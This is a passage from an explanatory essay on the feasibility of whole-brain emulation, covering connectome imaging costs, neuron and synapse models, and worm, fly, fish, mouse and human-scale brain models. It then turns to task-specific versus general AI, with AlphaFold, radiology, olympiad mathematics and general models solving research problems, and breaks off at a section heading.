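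People in the field now give much lower estimates for the mouse. In December 2024 Payne predicted a barcoded mouse connectome within five years at a hundredth of the earlier cost, if barcode variety and image volume both grew about tenfold a year. Schons thinks one could be made in about five years for $100 million. These are plans, and E11 Bio hopes to carry out its own. A more cautious programme at the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

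Progress in 2026 has mostly been in tools and smaller animals. In September, Januszewski and Jain reported in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that adding synthetic neurons to PATHFINDER's training data had made it faster and more accurate. They still listed "mapping a portion of the mouse brain" among the projects that such methods will help advance.

### How many microscopes a human brain would need

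If software takes over the proofreading, the microscopes become the bottleneck. LICONN is a useful starting point because it used a standard, fairly cheap microscope. It imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain, measured before expansion, in 6.5 hours.

- A year has 8,760 hours, so one microscope that never stops can do 8,760 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 1,348 such blocks.
- That is 1,348 × 0.001 ≈ 1.35 cubic millimetres a year.
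- A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1,200,000 cubic millimetres.
- The job therefore takes 1,200,000 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 890,000 machine-years.

A faster microscope, ExaSPIM, lights up a thin sheet of tissue at a time instead of scanning it with small spots. It collects about 56 times as many voxels per second, but so far only at a resolution too coarse for tracing every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's tissue preparation, the total would fall to 890,000 ÷ 56 ≈ 16,000 machine-years, or 16,000 microscopes running for one year or 3,200 for five.

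The fastest kind of electron microscope uses a beam split into 91 and, allowing for downtime, images up to 200 million voxels a second. With voxels 10 nanometres across, that is about 6.3 cubic millimetres a year.

| Method | Mouse brain, machine-years | Human brain, machine-years |
|---|---|---|
| LICONN as demonstrated | 370 | 890,000 |
| LICONN with optics 56 times faster | 7 | 16,000 |
| 91-beam electron microscope | 80 | 190,000 |

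Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 machine-years. An average speed closer to 130 million voxels a second per machine would roughly explain the difference. Electron microscopes are thus faster than LICONN today, but each costs between $500,000 and $10 million.

The LICONN totals are on the low side because they leave out failed sections and the time to load samples, and assume a single pass over the tissue. Light microscopes can separate only a few colours at once, so a team that wants to see many kinds of molecule has to wash, restain and photograph the same tissue again. Four passes would take 64,000 machine-years instead of 16,000.

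At 10 nanometres, a human brain fills about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. Storing them at two bytes each would take 2.4 zettabytes, which by one estimate is around 15% of all the digital storage that existed worldwide in 2025. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would leave about 19 exabytes. Large computing companies handle data on this scale. None of the requirements for measuring the wiring seems physically impossible, and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that dead tissue has a great advantage because it can be imaged for as long as necessary.

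### Three timescales of change

The update rules cover everything from a single spike to a habit formed over weeks. Modellers usually deal with three ranges of time separately.

The fastest is a neuron's response to its inputs, over milliseconds. One of the simplest models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats the cell as a leaky container that fills with charge. If u is the voltage across the cell's membrane, u₀ its resting value and I(t) the current arriving from synapses, then

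τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R I(t),

where R is the membrane's resistance and τ sets how fast the charge leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the model neuron spikes and its voltage resets. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952, which came from experiments on the giant axon of the squid, follows the flows of sodium and potassium separately and reproduces the shape of the spike as well. More elaborate versions divide the neuron into compartments, so that one branch can respond differently from another. Scientists understand this range best, although they still disagree about how many compartments and channels a faithful copy needs.

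Synapses also change in strength over milliseconds to seconds, depending on their recent activity. In the Tsodyks–Markram model, a synapse has a limited stock of resources, and each spike uses up part of it. If every spike takes half of what is left and the next arrives before the stock can recover, the responses shrink from 1 to ½ to ¼. Other synapses grow stronger with repeated use. Two synapses with the same starting strength can therefore respond quite differently to the same burst of spikes.

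The slowest changes come from plasticity and can last for hours, days or longer. A common rule strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. This rule fails to predict what happens at different firing rates or during bursts, so more advanced models track several spikes at once or the calcium that enters the cell. Neurons also grow new synapses and remove old ones over days and weeks, which changes the connectome itself.

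### Why the wiring does not settle the rules

A connectome shows which neurons contribute to I(t) in the equation above, but not the values of R, τ or the threshold, which depend on ion channels that are not visible in electron micrographs. The modeller has to adjust these values until the model behaves like the real cell.

Recordings of normal activity often fit more than one model of a circuit. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to C, and A and B always fire together because the same cell drives them both. C fires shortly afterwards. The wiring and the recording fit equally well with a strong synapse from A and a weak one from B, or the reverse. The two models would make identical predictions until A and B fired separately, and then at least one would be wrong. An experimenter can distinguish between them by making A fire alone and recording how C responds. Optogenetics, in which researchers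 use genes to make chosen neurons respond to light, allows such tests on many cells.

Randi and colleagues (2023) ran such tests on the roundworm, stimulating neurons in its head one at a time and measuring the responses of others, for 23,433 pairs in all. Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like signals that can act over seconds or hours, and researchers have identified 461 pairings of a peptide with a receptor that responds to it. The oxytocin pulses present the same difficulty, but in the worm it occurs throughout the nervous system, even though biologists know the worm's wiring better than any other animal's.

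### Frozen synapses

Most brain models leave out plasticity, keeping the strength of each synapse fixed from the start. Such a model can react to a taste or a touch, and it might retain information for a while through circulating activity, but it cannot form a lasting memory. Schons counts plasticity among the components that any real emulation must have, and says that no existing model includes them all.

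Modellers keep synapses constant in their models mainly because they lack data on how synapses change. Getting that data requires observing the same synapse before and after a change, but electron and expansion microscopy both require dead tissue, so they can show each synapse only once. Comparing a trained animal with an untrained one helps less than it might, because synapses differ somewhat even between genetically identical worms. Researchers can follow living cells in a dish, but those cells lack the signals they would normally exchange with the rest of a brain and a body. Zanichelli and colleagues think the field largely cannot track such structural changes reliably in living brains.

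A static brain map can be more informative when combined with other evidence. In 2026 a team led by Columbia University mapped part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish, which learns to predict its own sensory signals. By combining the map with other evidence about the circuit, the team built what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. This is encouraging, but the circuit's function was known, so the team could check its model against what the fish was supposed to learn. Koene came to think that emulation would need this kind of functional knowledge.

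Small molecular changes can noticeably affect how a person learns and feels, which offers some clues about how accurate the rules have to be. Sedatives called benzodiazepines interfere with the formation of new memories while leaving old ones mostly intact. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion. Losing a night's sleep makes it harder to retain what one learned the day before. Studies have also linked a one-letter variation in the gene for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, to differences in thinking, although those effects are small and inconsistent.

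Benzodiazepines strengthen the response of the brain's main inhibitory receptors within milliseconds, so their effect on memory does not show that the slow rules for adjusting synapses are especially delicate. People who take these drugs also remain recognisably themselves, which suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble its original on medication. But a drug acts on a brain that has many ways of keeping itself stable. A model may lack some of them, and its errors could build up, since each wrongly adjusted synapse affects the activity that adjusts others. Nobody can quantify the accuracy required until a model with working plasticity has run for a long time alongside a real animal.

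### Recording a living brain

The most direct way to fit the rules would be to record every spike from all the neurons in a brain at once, for long enough to see the animal learn. No one has done this in any species. Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold at 90% of neurons, and the closest attempts reach about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm. These recordings last minutes or hours and are usually too slow to show single spikes.

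Researchers rely mostly on calcium imaging, in which neurons carry an added protein that glows when calcium enters during activity. The glow rises and fades more slowly than a spike. Voltage imaging tracks the electrical signal directly, but the image is dim and needs strong light that harms the cells, so sessions tend to last only minutes. Electrodes record every spike of the neurons beside them, but each electrode damages the tissue it passes through. Small animals aren't always easier to record. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow.

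The larger the brain, the further current recordings fall short. Schons uses a target of 200 samples per neuron per second, which for a mouse means 14 billion samples a second. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons roughly once a second, which is 14,000 times too slow. For a human the target is 17.2 trillion samples a second, about 17 million times the rate of those mouse recordings. Recording rates have improved about a thousandfold in forty years, but physical limits make that trend hard to continue. Brain tissue scatters light, and the best microscopes can resolve individual neurons only to a depth of about 1.3 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of a human brain at this level of detail will never be achievable.

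### Inferring what neurons do from how they look

If nobody can record most of the neurons in a large brain, researchers have to infer their behaviour from other data. The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that scientists would need to predict what neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release. The plan is to collect wiring, molecular labels and activity from the same small animals, train a model to predict activity from the other two, and then apply the model to brains where only the structure is available.

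In mouse cortex, the strength of a synapse can already be estimated from its structure. Holler and colleagues (2021) measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that size reliably predicts strength. Researchers are starting to collect the data for a more ambitious attempt to relate structure to activity across a whole brain. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary release of a dataset with both whole-brain activity and structure from one larval zebrafish. Such datasets are expensive. Schons reports that an earlier zebrafish project of this kind has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

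Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, which seems fair. The size of a synapse indicates its current strength but not how that strength will change, so the method is most advanced where the rules were already easiest to find. A model trained on fish may also fail on human cell types that fish do not have, and researchers would have no complete human recording to check it against. No one knows how many molecules to label, either. Schons raises the possibility that hundreds are needed, and a team that discovered this after scanning a person could not scan again, because the first scan would have destroyed the brain.

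If the inference worked, it would make each additional emulation much cheaper. Human neurons of the same type presumably follow much the same rules, apart from genetic differences, so researchers could learn most of the rules once and then pay only for a scan of each new person. It would also loosen the meaning of component-level understanding, because a neural network that could infer the right values for a neuron's equations from an image would let engineers copy the neuron without knowing why it has those values.

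## What digital models of brains can do so far

Researchers have built computer models of nervous systems ranging in size from a worm's to, very roughly, a human's. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for their report on the field, set five conditions for a "minimal brain emulation":

1. The model includes nearly all of the brain's neurons.
2. Its wiring comes from an accurate map of the synapses.
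3. It represents the variety of cell types.
4. Each neuron is at least a point neuron, which adds up its inputs as if they all arrived at one spot and fires when the total is high enough. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is an example.
5. It tracks time finely enough to represent individual spikes.

These conditions are lenient. They do not require plasticity, which Schons considers essential, so a model that could never learn anything might qualify. Nor do they require neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond. Even so, the best candidate so far, a model of the fruit fly's brain, is borderline. The report also scored 12 well-known models on ten aspects of realism. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the models did well on wiring, but their builders had done little to test them against behaviour.

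### The worm

With only about 300 neurons, the roundworm *C. elegans* looks like the easiest animal to emulate, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation. Part of the difficulty is getting a reliable map of its neural connections. The 1986 map combined pieces of five different animals, and later maps of single worms show that up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms. Nobody knows how much these differences matter for a model.

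The larger problem is that modellers know too little about what each neuron does. Only a few of the worm's neurons seem to spike. Many others signal with voltages that rise and fall smoothly, so a standard spiking model does not fit them. To measure those voltages precisely, an experimenter has to cut open an immobilised worm and attach electrodes to one or a few cells at a time. Imaging covers more cells but samples them much less often. Zanichelli and colleagues describe recordings from about 60 crawling worms. These covered some 150 neurons in the head, half of the worm's total, for 16 minutes per worm at fewer than two samples a second.

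OpenWorm, a community project started in 2011, tried to work around these gaps. Because researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, the project estimated the rest from similar channels in other species. Its simulated worm can crawl, but the neurons send signals to the body without receiving any back.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the missing feedback. It places 136 neurons in a simulated body with 96 muscles, which moves through a simulated fluid. Each neuron has many compartments and up to 14 types of ion channel, far more detail than a point neuron. The team checked its cell models against electrical recordings from five representative neurons and assigned values to the others by grouping them with cells of similar function. It then adjusted the synapses until the activity of the simulated neurons rose and fell together in roughly the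 same pattern as in real ones. The simulated worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Deleting synapses or gap junctions from the model changed its neural activity and made it worse at moving forward.

BAAIWorm includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, so it fails the first condition. Its synaptic strengths were also fitted to recordings, and a different set might have matched them too. It reproduces one behaviour, while a real worm also sleeps, searches for food and learns to avoid harmful smells. No worm model yet includes the neuropeptides that carry many of the animal's signals outside its synapses.

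Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms, without using the worm's wiring, to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, based on how quickly the results improved with more data. Such a network is a simulation rather than an emulation, because its training doesn't make its internal connections match the worm's.

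### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, but modellers have had more success with it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a map of an adult fly's brain into a working model of 127,400 neurons with some 50 million synaptic connections. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. If v is the neuron's voltage above its resting level and g is the input it has recently received, then

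T dv/dt = g − v and τ dg/dt = −g,

where T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5. When another neuron spikes, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two. The jump is upwards if the sending neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory, which software had predicted from the microscope images. The neuron fires when v reaches 7 millivolts. By these equations, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so a neuron usually needs many spikes close together.

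Nobody trained the model to behave like a fly. Its only adjustable number was 0.275, and all the others came from the map or from earlier work on flies.

The researchers made chosen sensory neurons fire at a set rate and watched the activity spread through an otherwise silent simulated brain. They looked mainly at feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, which is good evidence that the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

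The team then compared the model with living flies. Using optogenetics, it switched on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and noted whether the proboscis moved. It moved for 14 types. The model had correctly predicted 10 of these and wrongly predicted movement for one other type. These counts are more informative than the model's 95% accuracy, because most of the neurons had no effect and predicting "no movement" every time would have been 87% accurate. Over all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were right. Without the 106-type screen, the figure was 84%.

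Some of the correct predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very concentrated sugar, and experiments confirmed both points. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would excite the cell strongly, and recordings from real flies confirmed this.

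The mistakes are just as useful, because most have an identifiable cause. In a real brain, one neuron can activate another by silencing a third that was inhibiting it. That can't happen in the model, because every neuron is silent until a signal reaches it, so there is no inhibition to remove. The team thinks this is why the model's prediction for a neuron called Phantom was wrong. The model also failed to predict the effect of a neuron called Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, flies behaved as if the whole neuron had been silenced. This suggests that Usnea acts through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

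Counts of the neurons in a fly's brain range from about 130,000 to 140,000, so the model includes at least 91% of them. This meets the 90% threshold in the published report but may fall short of the 95% threshold on the report's website. The model meets the conditions on wiring, point neurons and timing. It is doubtful whether it meets the condition on cell types, because all its neurons follow the same equation with the same constants and differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

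### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu works, released a video of this model controlling a virtual fly. The fly follows taste cues towards a piece of banana, stops to clean itself when virtual dust settles on it, and then eats. The company had announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, but its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the project more modestly as an integration of existing models of the brain and body.

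| Part of the performance | What produces it |
|---|---|
| Sensing food and dust | The team chose which sensory neurons each event activates, and how strongly |
| Starting to turn, groom or feed | Signals spread through the wiring model |
| Converting brain activity into commands | A few output neurons act on the body through links that the team set by hand |
| Moving the legs | Controllers trained to imitate real flies work out the movements |
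| Seeing | A separate model of the visual system supplies activity that so far has little effect on behaviour |

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon Systems uses a handful of them, including two for steering and one for forward speed. The company compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable for predicting where the fly goes, but it also means that the simulated fly's lifelike walk is not evidence about the connectome.

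Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made the same point with a "digital sphinx". The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the team connected a model of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body, then got the fly to walk by training a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network joined to the body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed and suggested calling the result a digital twin or an embodied model.

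The criticism is strongest for walking. The circuits that start grooming and feeding have better support because the 2024 study tested them in real flies, and shuffling the connections broke the feeding response. Eon has not shown a similar comparison for the complete virtual fly, and it says its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company still plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Even optimistic estimates for mapping a mouse's wiring are around five years.

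### The male fly map and the flies that play Doom

The map behind Eon's fly covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. In September 2026 Google, Janelia and their collaborators published a single map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. It contains about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, and Januszewski and Jain describe it as the largest brain map to date. Modellers can now trace a command from the brain to the motor neurons, and might eventually replace some of Eon's hand-set links with measured wiring.

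The list of connections is free to download (1.1 gigabytes), and within days programmers had connected it to video games. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes a version of Doom by the software engineer Alex Wormuth. Each frame stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and a program converts the resulting activity into button presses. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells as a kind of punishment. Another programmer connected the model to Super Mario 64, and a short clip shows Mario repeatedly flying into a wall.

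These demonstrations show that the data are easy to obtain and run, but not that a fly's nervous system can play Doom. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the map does not include the equations for the neurons, the links from the game to the senses and from the neurons to the controls, or any rule for learning. The programmer has to invent all of these, and they can affect the result more than the map does. For instance, stimulating dopamine cells does not make the model learn unless someone has also written a rule for how dopamine changes the synapses.

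A fair test would run the same program on scrambled wiring, and researchers have begun to do this with artificial tasks. In an October 2026 study that Popular AI describes, the real wiring did better on two cognitive tasks than versions in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. Another study found no consistent advantage in hashing, which turns data into short codes. Fly wiring may therefore be a useful design for some artificial networks, which is relevant to neuromorphic AI but has little bearing on whether the model works like a fly.

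### Fish and mice

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can record activity across nearly the whole brain. ZAPBench is a public test of how well models predict what that activity will be next. It uses about two hours of recordings from one fish, covering more than 70,000 of its roughly 100,000 neurons at about one image a second. Researchers held the fish's head in place and showed it moving patterns, flashes and other scenes in nine experiments.

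One of these models, by Immer and colleagues (2025), works on the three-dimensional video without first separating it into neurons. The team trained it on eight of the experiments and held back the ninth to test it under unfamiliar conditions. In that test, it predicted the next moment better than later ones. Training it first on two other fish did not help. The model has no body or senses, and its data are too slow to show spikes, so it is a simulation however well it predicts. Still, ZAPBench gives the field a common score, which it has mostly lacked. Zanichelli and colleagues expected the wiring of the same fish to follow, which would let modellers find out how much a connectome improves the predictions.

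A smaller project has already tried to predict activity from wiring in this species. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in the part of the brainstem that holds the eyes steady, and built a very simple model from the connections. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, measured in 20 other fish. As with the fly's feeding circuit, the researchers already knew what the circuit was for.

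There is no whole-brain model of the mouse based on measured wiring. The Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. The best data come from the MICrONS project, in which researchers recorded activity in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue.

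The MICrONS project produced a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex. *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, says the team recorded neurons in mice watching hours of action films, including *Mad Max*, and trained an AI model on the data. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that the twin of one mouse could then predict the locations and types of thousands of its neurons, as well as connections between them. The team checked these predictions against electron microscope images of the same mouse's brain. The model had therefore learned some information about the brain's structure from activity alone. The twin is not an emulation, because it is still an artificial network, but it shows that detailed recordings can reveal more about the brain's mechanism than one might expect.

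### Eighty-six billion simulated neurons

The brain model with the most neurons comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. It has 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, as many as a human brain, and takes two minutes to simulate one second of brain activity on about 14,000 graphics processors. It meets the conditions on neuron count, neuron type and timing.

The Fudan model does not reproduce a real brain's wiring. The team estimated the connections from an MRI scan, which shows the main pathways between regions but not which neuron connects to which. The model has 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, far fewer than a real brain has. The researchers compared its overall activity with brain scans, but many different wirings could produce similar scans. The model contains no person's memories, and there is no reason to expect it to think. Zanichelli and colleagues reasonably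 treat human-scale runs of this kind as tests of computing feasibility. This one shows that existing hardware can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, though the neurons are very simple and the simulation runs slowly.

### Stanford's digital twin

The Stanford project that The Transmitter reported in November 2026 starts from recordings of people's brain activity and does not attempt to model individual neurons. It will use a powerful MRI machine to locate activity to within about a millimetre. Because MRI is slow, the project will also use a wearable helmet that detects the brain's magnetic fields, which follows activity by the millisecond but is poor at locating the source. Chan (2026) reports in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the team was still waiting for ethics board approval before recruiting volunteers.

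In the first of ten planned rounds, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer memory questions and describe their experience, first in one scanner and then in the other. The team will train a large neural network on the results and test it on conditions it was not trained on.

At the level of neurons, the finished model will almost certainly be a simulation rather than an emulation, because very different patterns of spikes among thousands of neurons can add up to the same reading. It could still be an emulation at a coarser level if its parts corresponded to brain regions and affected one another as the real regions do.

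Predicting the effects of interventions might show whether the model shares the brain's mechanism, which predicting ordinary scans can't do. The researchers hope to predict what happens when someone disturbs a brain's activity, for example to move it from a diseased state to a healthy one. If the model got such cases right without having trained on them, that would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism.

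Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) also proposes that a model made to match both kinds of scan, along with people's behaviour, will show finer detail than either scanner can, comparable to recordings from inside the brain. The mouse twin partly supports this, but the mouse data already showed individual neurons, and the team could examine the animal's brain afterwards. Researchers can record from inside human brains only in clinical settings and in very small areas, so they could check only a little of what the model predicts.

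### How far wiring goes

The fly results support a limited version of Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that people could copy a brain without understanding how the whole of it works. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same simple rule, and the model still revealed something new to the researchers about the Ir94e neurons. But they had to know which neurons detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis to start the experiment and interpret the result. They needed to know much less about what the neurons in between do.

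Feeding and grooming were also favourable cases. The team chose them partly because other researchers had already studied their inputs and outputs in detail. Both are quick reactions, which give small errors little time to build up, so the 91% success rate may not carry over to courtship or to behaviour that depends on what happened an hour earlier.

A wiring diagram leaves out some of what controls behavior. A hungry fly extends its proboscis to sugar more readily than one that has just eaten, but a meal does not rewire the brain. The difference must come from chemicals and the states of individual cells, which the diagram does not show. Eon Systems lists hunger, arousal, mating state, hormones and learning among the things its fly model mostly lacks. None of the connectome-based worm and fly models described here has reproduced an animal's learning.

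The worm's example suggests that even a small brain can be hard to emulate. An ordinary computer can run a model of the whole worm, but modellers don't know enough about its parts. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons until they knew how each one responds to its inputs, then simulating the animal's full range of behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this would take thousands of hours of experiments and that the group had not published a budget. The project would be the most direct test of the hypothesis so far, because the modellers would understand the worm's components nearly completely before they could fully explain its behaviour.

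## Task-specific AI and how fast it has advanced

Engineers have built AI systems that predict the shapes of proteins, read X-rays, write software and prove theorems, all without copying a brain, while neuroscientists are still working out how a worm's 300 or so neurons respond to one another. The older AI systems are mostly task-specific, but many of the strongest recent results come from general-purpose models applied to one task.

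### Breadth, design and independence

People who call a system "narrow" may be referring to its breadth, its design or its independence. Breadth is how many tasks the system can do to a useful standard. Design is whether its makers built or trained it for those tasks in particular. Independence is how much it does between human instructions. These properties vary separately. For example, a thermostat does one thing and can run for years without attention, while the chatbots of 2023 could discuss almost anything but did nothing until someone typed a question.

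Whether a system counts as task-specific depends on its breadth and design, not on how independently it operates. This definition fits some systems better than others.

| System | Breadth | Design | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Built for it | Chooses every move in a game |
| AlphaFold | One kind of prediction | Built for it | Returns a prediction when a scientist supplies a protein |
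| Radiology classifier | One or a few findings on one kind of scan | Trained for it | Flags a scan for a doctor |
| Language model fine-tuned for coding | Coding, plus much of what the original model could do | Trained broadly, then for coding | Works through long tasks |
| General agent given one job | Very wide, though its user needs only a part | Not designed for this job | Works through long tasks |

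The chess engine, AlphaFold and the radiology classifier fit the definition. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a less obvious case because in 2017 it used one learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each player was narrow even though the method was general.

The fine-tuned coding model is harder to classify. Its makers designed it for coding, but extra training in one skill does not usually erase the others, and it can presumably still draft a letter. The general agent isn't task-specific at all. A company that uses one only to process refunds has narrowed what the agent does, but not what it can do. (Whether such limits make AI safe is a separate question.)

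How broad a system seems also depends on who counts its tasks. A programmer may see AlphaFold as performing one function, but biologists use it to answer thousands of different questions. Definitions of AGI raise the same difficulty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. To apply this definition, somebody has to list the kinds of work and decide where one ends and the next begins.

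### AlphaFold and the proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. To build AlphaFold 2, DeepMind trained a neural network on roughly 170,000 structures already found this way. Given a new chain, the system first looks up related chains from other species. If two positions tend to change together across species, they probably touch each other in the folded protein, and the network uses many such clues to place the atoms.

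Every two years, a competition called CASP tests methods for predicting protein structures, using structures that nobody has published yet. It scores each prediction from 0 to 100, roughly according to how much of the protein chain is in the right place, and a score of about 90 is comparable to experimental accuracy. On the hardest proteins, the first AlphaFold had a median score of a little under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 had a median of 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median across all the proteins that year was 92.4.

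AlphaFold has held up well. DeepMind's free database now has more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of the system's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even some of the most confident ones were wrong in places. They recommend treating predictions as good hypotheses that speed up experiments but don't replace them.

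Protein folding suited this approach unusually well because it had a large public collection of known structures and an agreed way to score new predictions, and few human jobs have either.

### Radiologists ten years on

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

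The first part of the forecast soon looked right. In 2017 a Stanford team's CheXNet, a network trained on about 112,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists on a test of 420 images. By 2025, according to Deena Mousa's *The algorithm will see you now* (2025), US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. But that same year, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, and average pay was about 48% higher than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton spoke, to more than 400 radiologists.

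A classifier like CheXNet looks for conditions chosen in advance, in the kind of image it was trained on. Radiologists have to notice whatever is wrong, including things nobody asked about. Models also often do worse on scans from hospitals that did not supply their training data. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images, and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If a machine did all of the reading, a radiologist could handle at most about 1.6 times as many cases (1 ÷ 0.64). Cheaper and faster scans might easily create that much extra demand.

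Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of his forecast about image analysis, but his advice to stop training radiologists assumed that analysing images was their whole job.

### Two accounts of general ability

Suppose that AI keeps improving at one task after another. There are two common ideas about how this might lead to general AI.

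On one account, engineers reach general AI by building one system for proteins, another for X-rays, another for driving, and so on, until the collection covers nearly everything people do. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) develops a version of this view in which many separate AI services together provide general intelligence. A forecaster who accepts this view can check how far each field has come and estimate how long the remaining progress will take, as Hanson did in an informal survey of researchers.

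On the other account, skill at particular tasks is a by-product of general training. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, only to predict the next word in a huge body of text. After seeing a few examples in its prompt, the model could translate sentences or do simple sums without separate training for either.

If the modules account is right, specialist systems should keep outperforming general models at their own tasks, and progress on one task should be little help in predicting progress on the next. If the by-product account is right, general models should overtake the specialists, and their scores on many tasks should rise together.

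In mathematics, a general-purpose model has overtaken specialist systems. In 2024 two specialist systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, scored 35, enough for gold. It worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

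By late 2026 such models were working on open research problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In October the company posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them. The same month, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. An internal version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, found the core of the algorithm without human input.

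The best systems for predicting protein structures and playing chess are still specialists, such as AlphaFold and chess engines. Both work on data very unlike ordinary text, and chess engines also benefit from searching millions of positions quickly. A general agent can make up for its weakness at these tasks by running the specialist program, which then becomes part of a more general system.

### A coding specialist against the generalists

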